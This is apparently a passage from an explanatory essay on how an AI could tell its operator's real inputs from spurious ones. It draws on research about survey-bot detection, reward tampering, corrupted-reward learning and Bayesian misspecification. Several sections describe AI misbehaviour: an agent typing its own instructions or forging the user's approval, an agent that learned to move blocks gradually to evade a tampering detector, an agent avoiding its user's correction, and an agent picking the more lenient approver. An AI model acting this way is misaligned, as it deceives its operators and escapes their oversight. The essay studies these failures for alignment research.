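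Accuracy doesn't show this because it counts every error equally. Without a filter, the machine would accept all 50 of the cat's inputs and still be right 99.5 per cent of the time, so the filter improves accuracy. But suppose losing an important message is c times as bad as accepting one of the cat's inputs or losing an ordinary message. The filter prevents 49 errors with the cat but loses, on average, 9.9 ordinary messages and 15 important ones. It therefore does more harm than good when 9.9 + 15c exceeds 49, which happens once c is above about 2.6. For a message like "don't send that", c is surely much larger.

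A designer could make the filter more lenient. Most filters compute a score s(x) for each input x, with higher scores for stranger inputs, and reject x if its score is above a threshold t. The two error rates are

false acceptance = P(s(x) ≤ t | x is spurious),

false rejection = P(s(x) > t | x is the human's).

Raising t increases the share of the cat's inputs that the machine accepts and reduces the share of the operator's messages that it rejects, or leaves them unchanged. Lowering t does the reverse. For example, a higher threshold might reject 80 per cent of the cat's inputs, 0.02 per cent of the ordinary messages and 10 per cent of the unusual ones. The operator would then lose 5 important messages instead of 15, but the machine would accept 10 of the cat's inputs instead of 1. Reducing both errors requires a score that better separates the operator's unusual messages from the cat's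 inputs.

Such a score is hard to learn from examples. A filter trained on past input learns what human input usually looks like, and 99.5 per cent of the human examples here are ordinary. A training procedure that minimizes total errors gains very little from getting the other 50 right, especially if they resemble the cat's input. These unusual messages also matter most, because people type frantically, repeat themselves or contradict an earlier instruction when something has gone wrong.

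Some filters treat a rare answer as evidence that a respondent is fake. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) evaluates three ways to remove fake respondents, one of which is a trap question about some unlikely behaviour. Anyone who answers yes is suspected of being fake. This makes sense when hardly anyone does it, but the few people who do will look fake when they answer honestly.

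Zhang and colleagues found the same trade-off in real survey data. Their best single test flagged respondents who typed unusually fast or evenly, used very few keystrokes, or pasted text in ways that people normally don't. It flagged nobody in the in-person group and every AI agent that worked without human help, except one whose designer knew all the tests. When a person assisted the agent, the test caught 93.3 per cent of the surveys completed with an agent called Manus and 63.3 per cent of those completed with ChatGPT Atlas. Rejecting anyone who failed any of the five tests raised these figures to 96.7 and 66.7 per cent, but it also rejected 2.4 per cent of the people tested in person (5 out of 211). Some of the tests they abandoned wrongly flagged more than 16 per cent of real people.

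To measure a filter's errors, we have to know, independently of the filter, who produced each input. Zhang and colleagues solved this by having research assistants run the survey in person. But a small sample gives little evidence about how a filter treats unusual people. If one person in 200 answers surveys strangely, the same rate as strange messages in the worked example, a group of 211 would contain about one such person. Someone who dictates her answers because she can't use her hands produces very few keystrokes, and quite possibly nobody like her took part. The same caution applies to Prolific's detector, which made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people, according to the company's researcher in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026).

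Tests of typing also work only as long as machines type differently from people. The agent whose designer knew all the tests in advance was never detected. Zhang and colleagues find some comfort in the fact that it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23 to run for a $1 payment. That should discourage people who fill in surveys for money, but not someone who wants to change the result of a poll, or an AI whose own goals favor putting a certain answer on record.

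### A robot that learns less from what it can't explain

A machine can learn more from some inputs and less from others, instead of sorting them into real and spurious. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* with a robot arm that carries a cup and learns from people who push it. The robot has a list of features that people might care about, such as the cup's distance from the table, and a weight for each one. If someone pushes the arm down, the robot gives more weight to staying close to the table.

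The robot can learn the wrong thing when a person cares about something that isn't on its list of features. Suppose she pushes the arm away from her body, and the robot has no feature for its distance from people. Her push also happens to bring the arm a little closer to the table. The usual method assumes that some combination of listed features must explain the push, so the robot wrongly learns that she wants the cup near the table. Tracking uncertainty about the weights doesn't prevent this, because the robot only compares its hypotheses with one another and never checks whether they are all wrong.

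Bobu and colleagues had the robot check whether the push was an efficient way to get the change it noticed. Let u be the actual push and u* the gentlest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount. The robot computes

β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions in which a push can vary, seven for this arm. Suppose ‖u‖² is 25 in some unit. If she pushed almost straight down, ‖u*‖² might be 24, which gives β = 3.5. If she pushed mostly sideways, a much gentler push would have moved the arm just as far towards the table. With ‖u*‖² = 4, β is only about 0.17, which suggests that the table was not what she had in mind.

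The robot converts β into a probability that its features explain the push, using earlier pushes from people who had been told what to correct. It then scales its learning by roughly this probability, so it learns as much as under the usual method when the probability is 1 and ignores the push when the probability is 0.

Twelve people tested both methods on four tasks. When they corrected something the robot had no feature for, the new method brought the robot's behaviour significantly closer to the ideal (p = 0.001). The two methods did equally well when the robot had the feature. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they did not rate the robot significantly higher on completing the task or on understanding how they wanted it done.

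That last result is to be expected, since the method only reduces learning. The robot no longer learns something false from the push, but it still doesn't learn what the person wanted. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this and call the method a first step. Ideally, they write, the robot would also identify the missing feature and add it to its model.

The more serious difficulty for filtering is that a low β has several possible causes. Bobu and colleagues note that a person whose push looks inefficient probably meant to correct something else, "or possibly nothing at all". An accidental knock from an elbow and a wish the robot has never encountered can get the same low β. Discarding both loses a real wish, which is a milder form of the earlier error of discarding the unusual message along with the cat.

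The follow-up work found errors in both directions. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues had twelve people guide the arm through a whole movement. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, a feature in the robot's model, most people lowered it gradually. The model's best path drops to the table at once and then stays just above it, so these sincere demonstrations looked noisy, and the robot could not clearly identify the goal from a single one. In another task, people kept the cup away from their bodies, a feature the model lacked. Some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that avoiding the laptop was the goal.

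More data helped with both problems. With all twelve demonstrations, the robot inferred that people wanted the cup near the table, and it became less confident about the laptop. So a robot that keeps inputs it can't yet explain has an advantage over one that deletes them. But this works for wishes that people express repeatedly, and an operator may slap her keyboard only once a year.

Bobu and colleagues add that a richer model makes the problem harder to detect, because some hypothesis will nearly always fit a given input. Their method also can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave. They think the right response to a poorly explained input depends on the robot's job. A robot that assists someone might ignore the input and carry on, while one that shares a task with her might stop and ask what she meant.

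### Asking the person to confirm

Asking about a suspect input is usually better than discarding it. In the worked example, the filter rejects about 74 inputs out of 10,000. If the machine asked about these instead, it would ask one question for every 135 inputs, and the operator could recover all 15 of her important messages. Most of the other questions would appear while the cat was at the keyboard and would probably get no sensible reply.

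The reply is another signal on a device, though, and how much it proves depends on what else could have produced it. Suppose the machine asks the operator to type a particular word, and she does so 95 per cent of the time. If the cat would type it once in a million tries, a correct reply multiplies the odds that it came from her rather than the cat by 950,000. But a program that can read the question will type the word every time. A correct reply multiplies the odds that it came from her rather than the program by 0.95, so it is very slight evidence for the program over her.

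Westwood tried to tell humans from language models by instructing humans to type the number 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi. His program typed 17 in every trial, and seven of the nine other models he tested also gave the human answer. Asking for confirmation can also fail when the input comes from a simpler source. A jammed Enter key will confirm any dialog box whose default button is "OK", and the operator's son may say yes just to get back to his game.

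A machine that asks only about strange input would never ask about a fluent message that somebody else had written. If it asked about everything, the operator would soon click through the questions out of habit.

The machine must also either stop or carry on while it waits for an answer. If it stops, a cat lying on the keyboard can hold up an urgent email. If it carries on, an operator who slapped the keys and ran to find a colleague may return to find the question on the screen and the email already sent. Stopping is clearly safer for an email, but may not be for a robot holding a heavy object above someone. Asking also can't always reveal what a person meant. If she meant something other than speed, the table or the laptop, and those are the only features the robot has, asking her which one she meant can at best establish that it was none of them.

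A second device makes confirmation more reliable because the same accident rarely affects both. The cat that walked on the keyboard probably won't also answer the operator's phone, but her son might use both devices. Survey platforms do something similar. Rothschild and colleagues point out that companies such as Prolific keep a lasting identity for each participant, check the device she uses and compare her behaviour across many surveys. A program that gets through one questionnaire would still have to build up a believable history. This probably works well against fake participants, but an operator may behave unusually in an emergency, and the same check might then reject her real messages.

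## When the AI operates the input device itself

The spurious inputs described so far came from animals, faults, other people and programs they had set up, but an AI can also produce them itself. If it works on the operator's computer, it may be able to type in the same window as she does, and the text in that window affects what it does next. Typing its own instructions there or altering hers would be wireheading. Deliberate and accidental cases need different remedies, because an AI with no reason to fake an input can still produce one by accident, for example by knocking a keyboard off the desk.

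### How an AI comes to type its own instructions

Suppose an AI earns a point whenever the word "yes" appears in the operator's reply box. Its objective is the signal itself, so typing "yes" over and over is the best solution to the problem its designers set, and a more capable AI will find that solution sooner. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical house robot that understands its objective correctly and discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which gives it the maximum reward.

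A better-designed AI would try to find out what the operator wants and value "yes" only as evidence of that. But if its model assumes that every word in the reply box comes from her, as inverse reinforcement learning usually does, it will also treat words it typed itself as evidence of what she wants.

An AI can also disturb the device by accident. A script may paste text into the wrong window, or a robot wiping the desk may press keys. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, expect accidents to be more likely when a single action can have large effects, and when the feedback passes through things the AI must handle for its task. A robot that stacks crates rarely needs to go near its supervisor's keyboard, but an agent that answers email works with the same windows and text boxes as the person who approves the emails.

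### Feedback stored in the position of two blocks

Most simulations for reinforcement learning can't represent any of these cases, because the reward reaches the agent by a route that nothing in the simulated world can touch. Kumar and colleagues dropped this assumption in a formal model and in a simulated environment. In the model, the world is in state Sₜ at time t. The agent takes an action Aₜ and also sends a query Kₜ to its supervisor. The supervisor's true feedback is

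Dₜ₊₁ = δ(Sₜ, Kₜ),

where δ is a rule that the agent's designer chooses. The agent never sees this true feedback. It receives

D̃ₜ₊₁ = c(Sₜ₊₁, Kₜ, Dₜ₊₁),

where c is the corruption function, the rule that turns the feedback a person gave into the feedback the machine receives. On a sound keyboard, c changes nothing.

The agent can interfere because the supervisor responds to Sₜ, the state before the agent's action, but her response passes through Sₜ₊₁, the state after it. If the agent seizes the keyboard, it controls the keyboard in Sₜ₊₁, and c may turn her "no" into a "yes".

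Without some assumption about c, the machine can't learn what she wants. It receives the same record whether she likes cake and the device reports this correctly, or she dislikes cake and the device reverses her reports. Everitt and colleagues paired worlds in this way to prove that, if every corruption function is possible, no policy can have a worst-case loss less than half that of the worst policy. A designer therefore has to know something about the device that its signals can't establish.

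The REALab environment is a simulated 3D world in which an agent collects apples. A program stores the agent's feedback in a register made of two blocks on the floor, a base block and an offset block, and the agent reads the distance between them along one axis. There is no separate reward channel. To store a 3, the program puts the offset block three units from where the base block originally stood. The agent can push, carry or throw either block. If it pushes the offset block 20 units further away, it reads 23 instead of 3 until the program next writes a value and repositions the block. If it moves the base block 20 units in the opposite direction, every later reading is 20 too high.

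This makes corruption easy to measure as the difference between the value written and the value read, but its cause is harder to establish. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers with the register from one that fails to maintain it, since an agent can bump into blocks while exploring. They recommend measuring both the corruption and the agent's success at its task, and comparing these results with a baseline agent's.

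The true feedback is also easier to define with a register than with a keyboard, because a program writes a definite number. With a person, D would be her actual reply, which is a given in the model. But if she slaps the keys in alarm, somebody has to decide what her reply was before anyone can measure how far the keyboard distorted it.

### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used this environment to test a method for removing the incentive to move the blocks. The supervisor gives each possible action an approval score that accounts for the action's long-term consequences, so the agent only has to pick the highest-scoring action at each step.

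Suppose an agent can either work or press a hidden button. The true score is 1 for working and 0 for pressing, but each press adds 5 to the next score the agent reads. If the agent always asks about the action it is taking, it reads 1 for working and 5 for pressing, so it learns to press.

With decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently, takes one and asks about the other. Suppose it draws working and pressing the button equally often. Whichever action it asks about, it presses the button half the time, and each press adds 5 to the score, so the button adds 2.5 on average. The average score is then 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 for working and 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 for pressing, which leaves working ahead by 1.

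Uesato and colleagues proved a general version of this. One of their algorithms multiplies each score by ∇ log π(k | s), the direction in which to adjust the policy π to make the queried action k more likely in state s. If the corruption adds an amount c′ that doesn't depend on the query, its average contribution is

E[c′] × E[∇ log π(k | s)] = 0,

because the action taken and the action queried are independent, and the second factor is always zero. On average, then, the agent learns as it would from uncorrupted scores.

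In the experiment, small apples were worth 1 and a large apple behind a door was worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the value read ever differed from the value written by more than 10. They tested approval with two standard learning methods, Q-learning and policy gradients. Q-learning estimates how good each action is, while policy gradients adjust the probabilities of actions directly.

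| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
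| Rewards that nothing could alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the reduction in tampering came before decoupling, because an agent that only looks one step ahead has no reason to walk across the room to a register, though it will grab one it happens to pass. Decoupling reduced tampering further with both learning methods.

The last row shows how often an agent disturbs the blocks by accident. That agent's reward did not depend on the blocks, so it had nothing to gain from moving them, but it still disturbed them in 6 per cent of episodes. The best decoupled agent disturbed them at the same rate, so removing the incentive reduced tampering to the level expected from accidents alone.

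The penalty for detected tampering failed because the agent learned to evade the detector. The detector, trained by Uesato and colleagues, caught all the tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

The percentages describe agents from 2020 in one simulated task, and they don't apply to current systems. Each percentage is an average over two training runs. A neural network, not a person, gave the approval scores, and it had already learned the task from the true rewards.

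The method also depends on what the corruption does. Suppose the button adds 5 only to scores for pressing. Questions about working then get an average score of 1 and questions about pressing get 2.5, so the agent learns to press. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and concede that their assumption is too strong for many real settings, though they suspect that the method would still help if such actions were rare. Keyboards are a bad case because an AI that can type may praise one option as easily as it can add 5 to every score.

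### The robot that stays where it misreads its supervisor

An assistance game seems safer, because the machine uses signals only as evidence of what the person wants. Everitt and colleagues report that researchers at conferences disagreed about this. Some argued that such an agent has no incentive to corrupt its own evidence. Others argued that it is as vulnerable to corrupted evidence as any other learner, because it never observes the person's goals, only actions that depend on them.

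The counterexample has two states, which we can picture as a workshop and a hall. A cart carries a robot and its supervisor between them. At each step, the robot can drive to the workshop, drive to the hall, or let the supervisor decide by pressing one of two buttons. She wants to be in the workshop. The robot knows how the game works but not which room she prefers.

In the workshop, the robot reads the buttons correctly, but both have the same effect on where the cart goes, so the robot can't learn from her choice which room she likes. In the hall, she presses "workshop", but the robot misreads it as "hall". Her button works only half the time, so the cart sometimes goes to the workshop and sometimes stays in the hall.

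Two explanations fit what the robot observes. In the true one, she prefers the workshop, the robot misreads her presses in the hall, and the "workshop" button is unreliable. In the other, she prefers the hall, the robot reads her correctly, and the "hall" button fails to keep the cart there half the time. Both predict that the robot will record "hall" every time and that the cart will leave for the workshop on half of those presses.

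Suppose these are the robot's only two hypotheses, and it starts with a probability of 0.9 that it reads the buttons correctly. Since each observation is equally likely under both, the probability is still 0.9 after a thousand presses. The robot concludes that she probably prefers the hall. The best policy it can find is to drive to the hall and stay there, which it can do without letting her decide again. This is the worst possible result for her, even though the robot reasoned correctly from its beliefs and never valued the signal for its own sake.

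A commenter on an early version of the example thought it didn't need the misreading. An automated system could replace the supervisor in the hall and always press "hall". A programmer could easily make such a mistake, and the robot has no built-in understanding of the difference between a human and an imperfect automated system. The robot would record every press correctly and still learn to stay. This version is closer to the keyboard problem, because the device works perfectly but the wrong party is operating it.

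The example is limited as evidence because the robot finds an existing fault and settles there, rather than creating one. Everitt and colleagues also point out that they needed a much more elaborate construction to mislead this agent than to mislead an ordinary reinforcement learner, so it may be less vulnerable in practice.

Everitt and colleagues also identify a way out. If sensory faults affect at most q states, the agent can learn the true value of every state, provided it can observe each value either from a state known to be free of faults or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, the correct observations outnumber the corrupt ones. The robot does not meet this condition because it learns about the supervisor's preference only in the hall. If she could also tell it in the workshop what she thinks of the hall, it could find its mistake. For this reason, Everitt and colleagues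 favor combining a person's actions with other evidence, such as stories and careful evaluations given in a controlled setting.

### Two reports and one keystroke

A small calculation shows when an AI that treats signals as evidence would go further and forge one. It has to write one of two reports and doesn't know which the operator wants. Report A is worth 10 if she wants it, B is worth 4 if she wants that one, and an unwanted report is worth 0. The odds are even. If the AI asks her first, it always delivers the right report, which is worth

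0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.

The AI itself could also type "A" in the reply box and then write report A. Suppose it would later believe the letter was her reply.

| Plan | Value by present beliefs | Value by the beliefs it will then hold |
|---|---|---|
| Ask, then write what she chooses | 7 | 7 on average |
| Write A without asking | 5 | 5 |
| Type "A", then write A | 5 | 10 |

An AI that uses the last column will type the letter. An ordinary design could lead to this if the AI predicts what will appear in the reply box, works out what it would then believe, and values the report accordingly. This method gives the right value for an honest question but the wrong one for a forgery. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved that an agent that plans this way, and learns a person's goals from a reward signal, behaves just like one that maximizes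 the signal, so treating the signal as evidence is not enough to prevent the problem.

Judging plans by present beliefs removes the AI's incentive to forge the operator's input. There is an even chance that the operator wants B, and a letter typed by the AI can't change that. Forging the input would deliver an unwanted report half the time, so it is worth 5. The AI asks the operator instead, because asking is worth 7.

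Everitt and Hutter enforce this by restricting the agent's actions. The agent makes two predictions about each possible signal: how likely it is to appear, and how likely it would be if it reflected what the person wants. It may take only actions for which the two agree. After an honest question, both predictions for "A" are 0.5. After the AI types the letter, they are 1 and 0.5, so the rule forbids typing it. Under this rule, the value of an action a becomes

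V(a) = Σ P(s | a) P(u) u(s),

summed over possible outcomes s and possible goals u. The signal has dropped out, and P(u) is the agent's present belief. Everitt and Hutter compare this with looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing milk should change my mind about whether there is any, but deciding to look should not. Forging the evidence is like deciding to look while putting a picture of milk in front of my eyes.

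The rule doesn't catch every interference. Suppose the AI swaps the wires of two buttons marked A and B. Each letter still has a probability of 0.5, so both predictions agree, but the AI will now deliver the wrong report every time. The AI gains nothing from this swap, but *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where an AI would gain from interfering. A coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the program can change the goal to a win for its opponent. A white win and a black win are still equally likely to be the goal, but the program gains because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

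An AI could avoid this difficulty if it understood where the letter came from. When the AI types "A" itself, the letter appears whichever report she wants, so it is not evidence of her preference and the probability should stay at 0.5. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses agents that learn a person's goals directly in this way. Under certain assumptions, their only reason to influence her feedback is to make it more informative. That is mostly welcome, though it could include interrogating her by force. But the designer has to specify how the feedback depends on her goals, because the agent never observes those goals and so can't learn the relationship from its data. Designers usually assume that the person is roughly rational, which does not describe feedback that the agent has altered.

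Present beliefs also differ from a present goal. The same paper describes an agent in a small grid that currently earns reward for collecting rocks, although its user wants diamonds. If the agent passes her, she corrects it. An agent that judges the future by its current reward, and foresees that her correction would change its later behaviour, walks around her and collects rocks. At a keyboard, such an agent wouldn't forge anything but might stop her from typing. An agent that ignores how a correction will change its later behaviour doesn't avoid her and ends up collecting diamonds. The AI with the two reports is unsure what the operator wants, and her reply is worth 2 more than guessing, so it has no reason to avoid her.

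None of this prevents accidents. Suppose the AI always means to ask, but one time in ten a script of its own fills the reply box with "A" before she can reply. The AI mistakes the letter for hers and writes report A, which is worth 5 on average. Its average result falls from 7 to 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.8. The rule about present beliefs doesn't prevent this because the AI never planned a forgery. When Everitt and Hutter argue that their agent will learn the right goals, they explicitly assume that signals stay intact unless the agent deliberately alters them. The loss is small here, but it wouldn't be small if "A" stood for deleting a customer's records.

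### Approval that the user never gave

The same problem arises when an agent needs a person's permission for a risky step, such as paying an invoice. The person may approve with a click or a line of text, and an agent that operates a computer may be able to produce either itself.

The AI could approve its own request for any of the reasons already described. If its training rewarded finished tasks, clicking "approve" would help it finish more of them. If it keeps notes for itself, it might write that the user seems happy with the plan and later read the note as a record of her consent. Or it might click through a series of pop-up windows to continue its work, including the one that was waiting for her. The log could show the same approval in each case, so to find out whether she gave it, an investigator would need a record of which program or device produced the click or text, not just the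 label attached to it.

An agent may also get the approval it needs without forging it. In the main example from Armstrong and colleagues, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and will adopt whichever goal the parent names. It is easier to succeed as a banker, so a child who already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" has a reason to ask the mother, and that choice determines the goal. Similarly, an agent that needs permission from one of two managers could always ask the more lenient one. The manager's approval would be real, even though the agent had in effect chosen the answer by choosing whom to ask.

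They also mention an algorithm that asks a user for a secret password and benefits when the correct one is entered. This gives it an incentive to tell her the password. If it does, she still types every character herself, on a keyboard nobody has tampered with, but her entry no longer shows that she already knew the password.

### What a secured device guarantees

The commenter on *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* who thought that people lack only a channel safe from hacking attributed this lack to physics. A universe is physically universal if, roughly, a suitable arrangement of the surroundings can bring about any change inside a given region. Perfect walls can't exist in such a universe, so no channel can stay isolated forever. The commenter thought it fairly plausible that our universe is physically universal.

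Even if it is, an engineer only needs a wall that a particular AI can't get through, not one that would withstand every possible arrangement of matter. Kumar and colleagues consider the feedback in many current uses of reinforcement learning secure in this sense. Robots, for example, often work in an area physically separate from the computers that calculate their rewards. So the objection identifies a real problem that can be partly solved. The remaining question is whether solving it would give people an output channel.

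Suppose the operator has a keypad with two buttons, "approve" and "reject". The keypad has its own small screen and no connection that would let the agent change its software. It signs each message using a secret number stored inside it, and the agent's computer accepts only messages with a valid signature. As long as the number stays secret, the agent can't forge an approval, however well it imitates her typing. This would stop the agent that clicks "approve" itself and the one that mistakes its own notes for her consent.

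A valid signature establishes that the message came from the keypad and that nobody altered it on the way. It doesn't establish that the operator pressed the button, or that she did so deliberately. If her sleeve catches "approve" as she reaches across the desk, the keypad will still sign the message. A fingerprint reader would help establish whose finger it was, but an accidental touch by the right finger would pass.

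Security also doesn't guarantee that the computer receives everything she communicates. The keypad could number its messages so that the computer could detect if one was lost in transit. But the numbering wouldn't cover a press that a faulty button failed to register, or the "no, wait" that she called out as she left the room. The keypad also has no button for "yes, but leave out the second paragraph". A secure keyboard in place of the two buttons would let her write that, though she would still have to write it there for it to count.

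The signature also doesn't prove that the person signing was told accurately what she was approving. If the agent writes the summary on the keypad's screen, she may sincerely approve a description that leaves out what matters. A designer could have the keypad display the exact email or payment instead, which would work well for a short email but badly for ten thousand lines of code.

Security therefore helps most with a narrow job such as authorizing payments, where few messages are possible and an accidental press is rare. It helps less when a machine must learn what somebody wants in general, because much of its evidence would come from conversation and shared work, which are hard to separate from the machine's own actions.

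## Why uncertainty about the channel's location is not enough

If no single device carries all of an operator's actions and nothing else, a designer might leave the choice of device to the AI. The AI could have a keyboard, a microphone and a camera, start out unsure which of them carries the operator's actions, and learn from experience. Wentworth dismisses this idea in one sentence of *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too*, saying that no such channel exists, but doesn't spell out the argument. The fuller version below is a reconstruction based on standard results about learning, and he might put it differently.

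### How an AI becomes sure of a falsehood

Suppose the AI initially gives a probability of one half to each of two hypotheses. Under the keyboard hypothesis, the operator's actions are exactly the signals from the keyboard. Under the camera hypothesis, her actions are the hand movements that the camera records. Both are false, since the cat also uses the keyboard and the camera also records twitches.

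Each hypothesis, combined with a theory of how people pursue their goals, gives a probability to whatever the devices record next. Say that one observation covers one second. Most seconds are uneventful, so both hypotheses predict well. The keyboard hypothesis gives the observations an average probability of 0.97 and the camera hypothesis 0.95. (The average here is the geometric mean, the number that gives the probability of the whole record when multiplied by itself once per observation.) By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two hypotheses after 1,000 observations, or about 17 minutes, are

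(0.97 / 0.95)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.1 billion to one

in favour of the keyboard. The starting probabilities hardly matter. If the AI had begun at a thousand to one against the keyboard hypothesis, it would still have ended at about a million to one in favour.

These odds compare the keyboard only with the camera. Suppose a correct account of who produced each signal gave the observations an average probability of 0.99. The same data would then favor it over the keyboard hypothesis by about 700 million to one. But this account isn't among the AI's hypotheses, and Bayes' rule divides belief only among those.

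Now the AI watches the cat walk across the keyboard. Under the keyboard hypothesis, the operator chose to type the resulting string. Suppose this makes the string a thousand times less probable than it is under the camera hypothesis. The odds in favor of the keyboard hypothesis then fall from about a billion to one to about a million to one, so the AI remains almost certain that everything typed is the operator's action.

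The AI's uncertainty about the channel's location, which the designer hoped would make it careful, lasts only until the data separate the hypotheses. After that, the AI is as committed to one false channel as if the designer had chosen it.

### What statisticians know about wrong models

Statisticians call a set of hypotheses misspecified if none of them is true. Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian learner's beliefs concentrate on a subset of its hypotheses as data accumulate, even if the hypotheses are misspecified. He called this subset the asymptotic carrier. It contains only the true hypothesis if there is one, but otherwise it may contain several, and the learner's beliefs may never settle among them.

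The hypotheses in this set are the ones closest to the truth by a particular measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) explains. If p(x) is the real probability of an observation x, and q(x) is the probability that a hypothesis gives it, the divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)].

The hypothesis with the smallest divergence gives the data the highest geometric mean probability over the long run. In the example, the two divergences differ by ln(0.97/0.95), or about 0.021 per observation, so after n observations the odds in favor of the hypothesis with the smaller divergence are about e^(0.021n). *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that belief also concentrates around the hypotheses of least divergence in much richer models.

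A learner can become confident in one hypothesis even when neither is better. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) considers a model with only two possible probabilities, 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose these are a coin's possible chances of landing heads, and the coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. If 100 tosses produce 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, in favour of 0.8, although both hypotheses are equally wrong. Odds at least this strong, in one direction or the other, occur in more than a third of such runs. With more tosses, the learner will eventually become just as sure of the opposite, and it will keep switching forever.

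Biologists have run into this problem with Bayesian methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees, which can become increasingly certain of a wrong tree when given large amounts of data. According to *Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution*, this happens when the candidate trees are nearly equally correct or incorrect, and the methods' confidence seems to grow faster than their accuracy.

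The reconstructed argument needs a qualification, because when every hypothesis is false, belief doesn't always settle on the least bad one. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which settling there requires further assumptions. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* describes a classification problem with infinitely many hypotheses in which a learner keeps most of its belief on bad hypotheses forever, though the particular bad hypothesis keeps changing. This doesn't help an AI looking for an output channel, because in such cases it would fail to find even the best of its candidates.

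Finding the best candidate might not help much either, because the divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts, not how well it captures what the operator wants. The keyboard hypothesis could score better because it predicts thousands of seconds of routine typing slightly more accurately. The camera hypothesis might be the only one under which her frantic waving counts as an instruction, but she waves for only one second a year, which hardly changes the average.

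The AI could notice that something is wrong. If the keyboard hypothesis would predict with an average probability of 0.99 when true, then an average of 0.97 over a long record is a warning sign. Bobu and colleagues gave their robot arm this kind of check. But the check can't reveal where the operator's actions are.

### The edge of a mountain

The argument so far would also apply if the operator's actions passed through one exact place that the designer had left off the list. Wentworth makes the stronger claim that they don't pass through any one exact place.

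A hiker who drops her car keys on a mountain doesn't know where they are, but they are in one definite spot, and searching longer makes her more likely to find them. A surveyor could measure every slope of the same mountain and still not find the exact line where it ends, because even all the relevant facts about the ground don't determine one.

Philosophers disagree about such cases. Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, think the mountain has an exact edge and nobody can know where it is. Supervaluationists, such as Kit Fine, think there are many acceptable ways to draw the edge, and a statement about the mountain is true if it is true on all of them. On this view, the summit is on the mountain, a car park ten miles away is not, and there is no answer to whether some boulder on the lower slopes is. Others think truth comes in degrees, so it might be true to degree 0.6 that the boulder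 is on the mountain.

For a machine, it matters which of these views is right. If epistemicists are right, it can reasonably spread its belief over possible edges, though it should not expect to find the real one. According to supervaluationists, there may be no fact about the boulder for it to be uncertain about. A degree of 0.6 also differs from a probability, because more evidence doesn't settle it. Someone who is 60 per cent sure where her keys are can expect more evidence to make her surer one way or the other, but the boulder is still on the mountain to degree 0.6 after all the measuring is done. A machine that treats the degree as a probability will go on collecting data when it should ask people to choose a boundary, as a national park has to choose one when it prints a map.

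Vagueness is only a small part of the problem with output channels. It is unclear whether a half-asleep typist is acting, but treating the keyboard as the output channel also gets clear cases wrong, because it counts the cat's typing as the operator's action and leaves out her shout of "stop". A rough outline of a mountain gets the clear cases right, because every acceptable edge includes the summit and excludes the distant car park.

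For the same reason, epistemicism wouldn't help the uncertain AI. Suppose there is an exact but unknown fact about whether each event in the room is the operator's action. Her actions might include a keypress at nine, a nod at ten and a shout at eleven, but not the cat's press of the same key at noon. The list of her actions could be exact even if no device or region of space contained all of those events and no others.

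Wentworth's reply to the commenter who posed the "what is X?" questions supports this reading. He agreed that the questions raised the right problems but called the commenter's label for them, "word boundaries", very misleading. That label implies that we already have a suitable map of things and only need to draw a line around the ones called "values" or "person". He thought that nobody knows what its axes should be, or whether a map is the right tool at all. A reply in the thread pointed out that a problem can feel fuzzy without the thing itself being fuzzy.

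Wentworth bases his hope for a mathematical framework on the rule of thumb that if a class of intuitions works well in practice, such a framework probably exists for it. The rule may be too optimistic, since he drew it from successes, and people use the word "mountain" well without a framework. In any case, he seems to think that a location is the wrong kind of thing to look for, not that human action is hopelessly vague.

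### Wrong about what she could have done

An AI that is wrong about the operator's channel will also be wrong about her options. If it thinks she acts only through the keyboard, it will compare what she typed with the other things she could have typed, not with phoning someone or walking away.

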